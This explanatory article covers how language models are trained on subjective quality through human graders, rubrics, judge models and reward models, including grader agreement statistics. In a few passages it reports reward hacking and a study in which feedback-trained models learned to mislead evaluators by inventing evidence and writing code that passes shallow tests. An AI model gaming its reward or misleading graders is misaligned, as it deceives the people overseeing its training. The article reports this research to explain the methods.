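# Human Graders, Rubrics and Judge Models: Training AI on Subjective Quality

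## Why subjective quality needs a substitute reward

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Later stages teach it to give the kind of answer people want, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can score answers to a mathematics problem with a known solution, but no such program can tell whether a letter of condolence is good. For tasks like this, developers train on a substitute for the quality they want. The score may come from people (human graders), from a model trained to predict people's verdicts (a reward model), or from a language model that assesses the answer (a judge model), often using a written list of criteria (a rubric).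 Whether the trained model improves as developers intended depends on how closely the substitute matches the quality they want.

### How a score changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and the number given to an answer is called the reward. A round of training samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, and then adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the tokens of well-rewarded answers become more probable and those of poorly rewarded answers less so. The policy doesn't need to be shown a good answer, and everything it learns about quality in this stage comes from the reward.

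"Well rewarded" needs a point of comparison. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. In the company's report on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the "advantage" of answer *i* in a group of *G* is

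$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

Suppose four drafts of a condolence letter score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.4, so the scores differ from it by −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2. The squares of those differences average 0.02, and the square root of that average, about 0.14, is the standard deviation. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. (*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes the standard deviation this way; code that divides by three instead of four gets ±1.2.) Training makes the worst draft less likely and the best more likely, while the two in the middle add nothing to the update.

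The advantages don't depend on the absolute level of the scores. They would be the same if a more generous grader had given 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. They would also be the same for 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41, so tiny differences between near-identical drafts affect training as much as large ones. If those tiny differences are only grading noise, training reinforces the noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a related side effect for right-or-wrong tasks, where questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never answers correctly produce larger advantages. With 16 answers per question, the number DeepSeek used, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of about +3.9, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets +1.

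Suppose a grader can spot a bad letter but gives all others the same score, so that four drafts score 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The bad draft gets an advantage of −1.7 and the others get +0.6 each, even if one of them is moving and two are dull. After enough rounds, the policy stops producing bad letters. Every draft then scores 0.5, every advantage is zero, and learning stops while the policy is still writing dull letters. To improve the policy further, the grader has to rank acceptable drafts correctly, which is much harder than catching bad ones. If it ranks two of them the wrong way round, training moves the policy toward the worse one.

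### Holding the policy near its starting point

Training on reward alone can ruin a model's language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages from books, using a classifier's rating of how positive the text was as the reward. With no limit on how far the model could move from its starting point, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The further they let it move, the higher the reward climbed and the less natural the text became.

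Their remedy was a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy trains on

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

where π is the probability that the policy now gives to answer *y* for prompt *x*, ρ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the price of moving away. An answer as likely as it was at the start costs nothing. One that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3β. For news summaries Ziegler and colleagues set β at 0.1, which makes that a charge of 0.23, on a scale where the rewards of the starting model's own outputs had a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary improvements are cheap at this price. A string of gibberish that has become 10²⁰ times as likely as at the start costs 4.6, and few rewards would cover it.

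*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) says the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those in the reward model's training data. The second purpose matters most for subjective tasks, because there is no reason to trust a learned scorer on text unlike its training data.

Standard GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective rather than in the reward. DeepSeek used a very low coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model was penalized only for drifting from a recent version of itself. Many GRPO implementations drop the penalty altogether, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a mathematical analysis of training on program-checked rewards. Dropping it is probably safer with these rewards than with others,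 because a program that compares a final answer with the right one gives the same result however strange the surrounding text has become.

### What a program can check

A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute reliably. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of its released model, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer to each mathematics problem in a fixed format so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek did not use reward models for these tasks because, in its experience, long training with them led to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the quality it is meant to measure. For general requests, it had no program that could compute the reward, so it used reward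 models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement-learning stage, because of the same risk of reward hacking.

Even a verifiable reward covers only what it checks. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for its final answer and format, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one passage. In response, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. A program can count that share, so this small part of readability could be checked automatically, though the added reward slightly lowered performance.

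Most of what people ask of a language model is hard to check against a correct answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) categorized the prompts that customers had sent to an early OpenAI model. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%, compared with 3.5% for classification and 2.6% for questions about a supplied text.

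A program can check that a condolence letter is under 200 words, spells the dead man's name correctly, and contains no unfilled placeholders or banned stock phrases. A letter could pass all these checks and still hurt the widow who opens it. Whether the tone suits a colleague or an old friend, and whether a shared memory comforts or intrudes, depends on the reader.

One sample prompt in Ouyang and colleagues' paper asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Code can count the story's words and look for "bear", "seal" and "beach", but it can't tell whether the friendship is believable or the ending is flat. In *Lecture 8* of a course on these training methods, Lambert shows two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. There is no right answer to look up, so trainers use preferences instead.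 If the prompt had also required lower-case letters throughout, code could check that part.

Medical advice has more checkable content than a story. A program could compare a dose with a published maximum, look up known drug interactions, or mark a multiple-choice question against a key. Advice can also be plainly wrong in a way a story can't, and a doctor can often tell. But the error may be a missing follow-up question, or a calm tone when the symptoms warranted an ambulance, and no simple rule can detect such errors in free text.

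Rewarding only the checkable parts would not solve the problem. Once every draft in a group has the right length and the right name, they all earn the same reward, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

### From the aim to the number

Trainers fill the gap with a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality during training. When the score comes from human feedback, a person reads an answer and judges it for the quality that trainers want, and that judgement is then turned into a number for the training formula. With a judge model, people are involved less directly, as writers of the rubric or sources of the examples, but somebody's judgement still has to become a number. Errors can enter at any step.

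The aim may be narrower than it sounds. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, and hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. Ouyang and colleagues said their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

People may then judge something other than what the researchers intended. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments, labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the summaries were largely copied, with the model lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a labeler in a hurry can check for copying much faster than for accuracy.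 The researchers concluded that the labelers had applied a different notion of quality from the one intended. That conclusion may be slightly unfair to the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues later found that labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and when they checked the ratings by hand, they generally agreed with the labelers.

Sound judgements can also be turned into a bad reward. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labelers would use the scale differently, and scores drifted as the policy's outputs changed. They switched to asking which of four texts was best. A programming error caused a worse failure by reversing the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations.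 The labelers' judgements were sound, but the policy was now training toward whatever they liked least, and it soon wrote only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the training run had finished.

A reward model's score predicts what a labeler would have chosen, combining helpfulness, honesty, tone and much else into one number. Developers often evaluate reward models by how accurately they predict those choices. Lambert calls that accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since it doesn't measure whether a policy trained on the predictions gets any better.

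### From human comparisons to rubrics

The method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the choices. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can easily recognize but can hardly define with a formula. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to modern language models in 2019. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used it to train a summarization model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights). People preferred its summaries to human-written references 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that had only been trained to imitate such references. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the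 method to train models to follow general instructions. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used PPO to train the policy to score well on it. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Judge models spread after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, first as a cheap way to evaluate other models. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes how the instructions to these judges gradually grew detailed enough to amount to rubrics; safety researchers had already been using models to apply written rules. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the success of verifiable rewards in mathematics and code added pressure by exposing the lack of anything comparable for open-ended tasks. Gunjal,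 Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers against them, and trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on the scores with GRPO. They treat a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best variant scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than the same model trained on the judge's plain 1-to-10 rating. The gain was much smaller over a model trained with a judge that saw a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini, which had supplied the training rewards, also graded the test.

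## Human graders and how far they agree

What a developer asks human graders to do limits what the reward can ever contain.

### Grading tasks

The most common task is choosing between two outputs. Most people can tell which of two condolence letters is better even if they couldn't write the better one, and Lambert gives this as a reason for collecting comparisons. The choice records which letter the grader preferred, but not why, by how much, or whether either was good enough to send.

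A graded scale also records how much better one response is than the other. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models, which has no tie. Without that option, graders who can't separate two responses have to pick one, and their guess is recorded as a preference. Most developers reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the size of the difference.

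Rating one output at a time, say from 1 to 5, can show that two outputs are both poor. But Ziegler and colleagues found that graders use such scales differently. Collecting ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot costs almost nothing, since users press the buttons themselves, but a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user disliked the tone or the facts.

Marking spans of text shows where the faults are. A grader who highlights "he is in a better place now" tells the developer much more than one who only clicks on the other letter. But highlights don't show how serious each fault is or how the faults add up, and marking them is slow. A rewrite shows both the fault and a way to fix it, and developers can train a reward model on an expert's before-and-after versions. But a rewrite shows only one fix, and another editor might have cut the sentence altogether. Graders can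 also write critiques, which give reasons but no number. Lambert says developers seldom make much use of these richer forms of feedback because they are harder to collect.

Marking and rewriting work best when faults come in order, as they do in a mathematical solution but not in a condolence letter. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who did this for mathematics on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. He found the first wrong line in a model's solution and corrected it, and the model carried on from there. He typically needed up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution.

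Some projects combine several tasks. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and grade the replies. According to IBTimes Australia's summary of the investigation, *Inside Project Lily*, the reviewers first write down what the user was trying to accomplish, then critique several versions of the reply and rate them from 1 to 7. Writing down the aim is sensible, because a reply's quality depends on what the user wanted. But the reviewer has to infer that aim from an anonymized conversation, and the user never sees the rating.

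### The workforce in 2026

OpenAI's early work on instruction following relied on forty contractors. By 2026 grading had become an industry worth at least $17 billion, by one analyst's estimate. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes Mercor, one of the industry's largest firms. Mercor began as a recruitment platform, so it already had specialists' résumés when AI developers started looking for experts. It now works with tens of thousands of experts and pays them more than $1 million a day in total. Software engineers are most in demand, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. Some experts can earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

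One of them, Alice Chiao, used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions based on cases from her own practice, sometimes as a worried parent and sometimes in the jargon of an intake form. When an answer could mislead or alarm a patient, she writes a safer one. Mercor's experts grade answers against a rubric they wrote after consulting other specialists in their field. Any disagreement among the specialists therefore has to come out while they are writing the rubric, because the grades don't show it once the criteria are settled.

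Mercor also hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Gold that this was difficult because people differ about what is funny, and proposed finding experts in each region's humour. That might help with jokes that depend on local knowledge, but not when two people from the same town laugh at different things and the developer who hired them needs a single score. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI was also seeking artistic judgement, working with music students from the Juilliard School to teach a model to compose.

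Advertised rates can overstate what graders earn. Outlier advertised $50 an hour to circe's friend, but half of his assigned tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25. If the two kinds of task took equal time, he averaged $37.50 an hour, not counting two hours of unpaid onboarding. He also earned nothing for a question that the model solved quickly. The platform eventually closed his account and declined to say which rule he had broken. This is one worker's experience with mathematics tasks, as told by a friend. Still, a grader who can lose the work without explanation has good reason to give the judgment he thinks the platform wants, even when he disagrees with it.

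Google's contractor GlobalLogic required a master's degree or a doctorate for its "super rater" program, and typically recruited writers, teachers and people from creative fields. Google laid off 200 of these contractors, according to a WIRED report quoted by Slashdot. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system to rate responses automatically. Human grading still continues, though. OpenAI's various projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

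### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two graders give the same verdict. This percentage can be high by chance alone. If two editors each pass nine letters in ten at random, without reading them, they will agree on about 82% of the letters.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement the editors reached, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them says "pass". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The table shows two invented batches of 100 letters.

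| | Even batch | Lopsided batch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both editors pass the letter | 40 | 78 |
| Only editor A passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Only editor B passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Both editors fail it | 40 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 79% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In the even batch, each editor passes half the letters. By chance, both would pass a letter 25% of the time and both would fail it 25% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.3 divided by 0.5. In the lopsided batch, each editor passes 88 letters. Chance agreement is then 0.88² + 0.12², or about 0.79, so the editors agree barely more often than they would by chance.

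Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh on lopsided batches and prefer Gwet's AC1. It uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where π is the average share of passes. For the lopsided batch, this lowers chance agreement from 0.79 to 0.21 and raises the score from 0.05 to 0.75. Which score to use depends on what the verdicts are for. At least one editor failed 22 of the letters, and the editors agreed on only 2 of those, so a developer who wants to find bad letters should take the kappa of 0.05 seriously.

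Published figures need the same care. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle ride-hailing requests, two annotators agreed on 78.3% of 23 pairs, with a kappa of 0.658. These figures imply chance agreement of about 36%, much lower than in either invented batch, so a similar percentage gives a higher kappa. The benchmark's own efficiency score matched one annotator on 52.2% of the pairs, with a kappa of only 0.179. Because there are only 23 pairs, changing one verdict moves either percentage by more than four points.

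People also disagree with themselves. Lambert notes that preferences shift during and after labelling and depend on how the developer frames the question. Disagreement between two graders can reflect these shifts as well as real differences of taste, and kappa can't separate the two.

### How far people agree on writing

In 1961, Diederich, French and Carlton of the Educational Testing Service published *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, for which 53 readers graded 300 essays by college freshmen. The readers included teachers of English and other subjects, as well as writers, editors, lawyers and business executives. They were given no criteria and sorted the essays into nine grades by their own idea of merit. 94% of the essays received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, on a scale where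 1 means their grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

The researchers found a pattern in the disagreement, with readers falling into five groups whose members graded alike. One group responded mostly to ideas and another to organization, while the others gave more weight to mechanics, to wording, or to a quality the researchers called flavour. Many of these readers were therefore measuring different things, each perhaps quite consistently. For a developer this is a worse problem than carelessness, because paying readers to concentrate harder won't make one who cares about ideas agree with one who cares about mechanics.

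Two decades later the psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the consensual assessment technique, which also gives judges no criteria, not even a definition of creativity. People experienced in a field independently rate how creative a set of works are relative to one another, each seeing the works in a different order. A work counts as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. Her panels often reached reliabilities above 0.7, which seems to contradict the essay study.

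Most of the contradiction goes away once it is clear what each number describes. A correlation of 0.31 compares one reader with one other reader. A panel's reliability estimates how closely its average would match the average of another panel of the same size. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, connects them:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where *r* is the typical correlation between two judges and *k* is the size of the panel. With *r* at 0.31, five readers give a reliability of 0.69 and ten give 0.82. All 53 readers together would give 0.96. The same grades can therefore be hopeless evidence about what any one reader will think and excellent evidence about what the average reader will think.

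Amabile's result therefore doesn't justify collecting one verdict per output and calling it expert judgement. Her judges also compared works by different people, which can vary a good deal. Training has to rank a policy's drafts for a single prompt, which tend to be much more alike, so judges would probably agree less about them.

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, compared editors' verdicts on whole texts with the passages they marked as faulty. "Slop" is a popular name for poor, generic text that people associate with AI. The researchers asked 19 people with backgrounds such as writing, linguistics and language technology to define it, and turned the answers into a list of faults. They then hired professional copy-editors, at $35 to $45 an hour, to judge news articles and short answers to search queries. Some of the articles were by people and others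 by Claude, GPT-4o or o1-pro. The answers came from five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each editor first said whether a text as a whole seemed to be slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled each fault. Three editors judged the same 45 articles and 10 answers.

For the three pairs of editors, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with passages the other highlighted. On the overall verdict of whether a text was slop, the kappas were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa looks poor here because slop was uncommon. But the editors labeled 36% of articles as slop on average, which isn't very rare, and using AC1 raised the scores only to between 0.07 and 0.21. If each pair used the label at about the average rate, these scores mean they gave the same verdict on roughly 50% to 57% of the texts, compared with the 50% expected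 from tossing coins.

The contrast between agreement on passages and agreement on verdicts is probably smaller than it looks. The overlap figures aren't corrected for chance, and an editor who highlights half a page will overlap with almost any other editor. The editors also gave their verdicts before marking anything, so the study compares a first impression with a close reading. An editor might well change their verdict after highlighting nine faults.

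Other results from the study help explain the split. The more passages the editors highlighted in a text, the more likely they were to have called it slop, with a correlation of 0.63. They seem to have been responding to much the same faults but drawing the line in different places. Agreement on whether a fault was present varied widely by type of fault. AC1 was 0.75 for factual errors and 0.73 for bias, but 0.24 for tone and 0.15 for structure. Kappa was low for every fault, though it too was highest for factual errors, at 0.18. For tone it was 0.01, which is discouraging for anyone training a model on writing that depends mostly on tone, such as condolence letters.

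### Errors that graders share

Scatter between graders shows up in kappa. A mistake that most of them make in the same direction doesn't, and may even raise it.

Tone is one source of shared mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked language models of the time for more or less assertive answers, had crowd workers mark the errors, and also checked answers themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and were less likely to spot them in the assertive answers. If a hundred such workers had compared a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, many might have picked the wrong one, and their agreement would have looked like a sign that their judgments were reliable.

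Models can learn to exploit this kind of weakness during training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages, and a DeepSeek coding model of similar size to write programs. They then gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After training on feedback, the models persuaded evaluators more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. On the reading task, the trained model got better at selecting or inventing evidence for a wrong answer. On the programming task, the programs often passed the simple tests evaluators tried but failed others.

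Both studies used models that are now far behind the frontier, so their figures are out of date. But the mechanism depends at least as much on the grader as on the model. A person with ten minutes to grade a long passage can't check everything, and there is no reason to think stronger models' answers are easier to check. Both studies also used tasks where someone could establish the truth afterwards. That isn't possible with a condolence letter, so the record doesn't show whether the grader was charmed or deceived.

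By 2026 the worry had shifted to graders who were using AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors working for OpenAI. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that companies regularly dismissed people for it. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

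The documents called AI-detection software unreliable and told reviewers not to use it. Reviewers were instead to look for signs such as repetitive wording or very quick work, and to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". They were also told not to reveal to a suspect what had given them away. Reviewers therefore rely on their own holistic judgement to decide whether a human made the original one, and Cox gives no figure for how often they are right.

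HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a summary of interviews in *New Scientist*, describes a worker who first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to put everything through it. Another worker said that only careless workers get caught, since anyone who knows the telltale signs can ask the chatbot to avoid them.

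Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many grades come from AI, and these accounts come from a handful of people. Some evidence from online surveys points the other way. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by Prolific, which supplies survey participants, that concluded chatbots had not yet infiltrated such surveys. But Prolific had chosen participants with high approval ratings. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had warned about the problem, pointed out that the company had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers test its detection tool. Answering a survey is also a different job from grading dozens of chatbot replies, so the study is weak evidence about graders either way.

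A fourth contractor told Cox that they chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output, and doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. This doubt is justified under simple assumptions. Suppose conscientious graders pick the better of two letters 80% of the time. If one in ten graders picks at random instead, the overall rate falls to 77%. If those graders always pick the letter they think is worse, it falls to 74%. Graders still choose the better letter in most comparisons, and the developer can compensate for the lower rate by collecting more of them.

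AI-written grades are a different problem. If one grader in ten pastes both letters into the same chatbot, those grades will share the chatbot's preferences, and collecting more comparisons the same way will add more of that bias. The developer would also be paying human rates for a model's grades without knowing which model produced them.

### What expertise, time and second opinions repair

Expertise helps most when a judgment depends on specialist knowledge. Chiao can recognize an unsafe answer about a child's fever that a crowd worker might miss. Expertise helps less with overall verdicts on prose, as the copy-editors' kappas show. In the 1961 study, the English teachers agreed with one another somewhat better than the readers as a whole did, with a median correlation of 0.41 against 0.31, but they could still disagree considerably over any single essay.

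Training graders together can remove disagreements about terminology. In the pilot round of the slop study, most disputes were about terminology and how much to highlight. Some editors thought "fluency" meant correct grammar, when the researchers meant natural-sounding language. But even after three rounds of guided discussion, the editors' agreement on sets of fault labels was between 0.37 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, which here gave partial credit for overlapping labels. Developers pay for the same process on a larger scale. Lambert describes a typical contract for about $500,000 in which buyer and supplier refine the goals as they go and discard much of the first batches.

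Instructions can also correct a known bias that graders share. The Project Lily documents included instructions for reviewers to steer ChatGPT away from flattery, emojis and "AI-speak", according to IBTimes Australia. A reviewer who enjoys flattery can still mark it down if told to. Such instructions work only for faults the developer has already noticed, and they replace part of the grader's judgement with the developer's.

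Graders' time is expensive. The copy-editors needed 10 to 15 minutes per article, at an average length of 871 words, which comes to about $6 to $11 per article for each editor. That is enough time to read an article properly, but they still disagreed in their overall verdicts. More time should help with the errors in Wen and colleagues' study, where evaluators had too few minutes to check the evidence, but it can't settle disagreements about how much a stiff sentence matters in an otherwise kind letter.

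The most general fix is double grading, in which two people judge the same output independently. Suppose that one of two letters is better and that each grader picks it 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Both will be right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If the developer keeps only the pairs they agree on, 94% of the labels will be correct instead of 80%. This calculation doesn't hold if the mistakes aren't independent. Graders who are misled by the same confident tone, or who consult the same chatbot, will agree even when they are wrong.

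Even when this works, the developer has paid two graders for every pair and discarded the 32% on which they disagreed. Those will mostly be close pairs, where both letters are acceptable and the choice depends on taste, and these are the pairs needed to train a policy that no longer writes bad letters. Keeping them and asking ten people instead of two would show whether readers split six to four or nine to one, but few developers will want to pay ten copy-editors to read every letter.

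## Reward models trained on human preferences

Training a policy takes far more grades than people can supply. A run that samples 16 answers to each of 10,000 prompts produces 160,000 answers. The policy also changes as it trains, so older grades may be for answers it no longer writes. Developers therefore collect one set of human comparisons, fit a reward model to it, and use that model to score the policy's answers.

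### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) introduces it by giving each item a hidden positive strength *w*. The chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}$$

A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so each strength is written as $w = e^r$, where *r* is the network's score. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

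$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose one condolence letter scores 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that a grader will choose the first letter 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

To train the network, developers look for the scores that make the graders' actual choices as probable as possible. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows, this means multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, taking the logarithm and reversing the sign, which gives the loss

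$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The pair adds 0.37 to the loss if the grader chose the letter that scored 1.2, and 1.17 if the grader chose the other letter. The size of the correction equals the probability the model gave to the choice the grader didn't make, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

The scorer is usually a pretrained language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. It scores each letter separately, and only the loss compares the scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.2 doesn't show whether a letter is good enough to send. The formula doesn't allow for ties. It also assumes that preferences are consistent. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 83% of the time. But real readers may prefer A to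 B for warmth, B to C for brevity, and C to A for tact.

### What a single score leaves out

If seven of ten graders choose letter A over letter B, the best-fitting difference in score is log(7/3), or about 0.85. The difference is the same whether all ten found the choice hard or seven love A and three hate it. The scores from a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number, therefore don't distinguish a close call from a split between two kinds of reader.

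*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this kind of training combines conflicting preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the result, saying that the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score if the preference probabilities for all pairs are known and each response can be assigned any reward.

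Suppose letter A quotes scripture, B is warm but secular, and C is short and formal. Six readers in ten rank them A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. Letter A beats each rival 60% of the time, for a Borda score of 0.6. Letter B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for a score of 0.7. Letter C gets 0.2. The reward model therefore puts B first. If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the model's fitted scores imply that about 58% of readers prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A.

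B may still be the best letter to send, since no reader ranks it last. But if the developer had never sampled C, A would have won instead. The reward for a letter thus depends partly on which other letters were in the data.

A reward model fitted to all five groups of essay readers from the 1961 study would learn a blend of their standards, weighted by each group's share of the grading. Reward models also combine different reasons for a preference into one score. A letter can gain a point by being warmer, shorter or better organized, and the policy gets the same number in each case. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models separately on six dimensions of preference and found that they often had difficulty capturing several at once.

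### Reward models that write an assessment first

A generative reward model is a language model that produces its verdict as text, usually after writing an assessment. Given two letters, it might write that the second is too familiar in tone for a colleague and then choose the first. It can apply different considerations to different prompts. It still has to combine them into one verdict, but a developer can read the assessment to see some of how it weighed them.

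Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding a verdict that matches the human one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that because there are only two possible verdicts, a model can choose correctly even when its assessment is worthless, and training then reinforces the assessment along with the choice. To address this, they used 12,000 comparisons for which people had written critiques. A language model extracted the key points from these critiques, and a second model learned to predict such points for another 48,000 comparisons without critiques.

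A correct verdict earns a bonus that depends on how well the assessment covers the key points. With *m* points covered correctly, *u* missing and *e* misstated, the score behind the bonus is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

An assessment that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. A misstated point lowers the score more than a missing one, which discourages the model from guessing. The researchers tried the method with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, and it raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks.

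### Votes, edits and screenwriters

A reward model for writing also needs examples of good taste, and researchers have looked for them in very different places.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to prompts. Votes cost nothing to collect, but a story can gain them because it appeared early or because its author has a following. The researchers kept only stories with at least ten votes, and paired two stories only if their votes differed by at least 25% and the winner had appeared later, with less time to collect votes. The longer story still won in 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until long and short winners balanced. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. A small model trained on the filtered set did better on the test than the same model trained on more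 than a million pairs without the length balancing, which levelled off at 70%.

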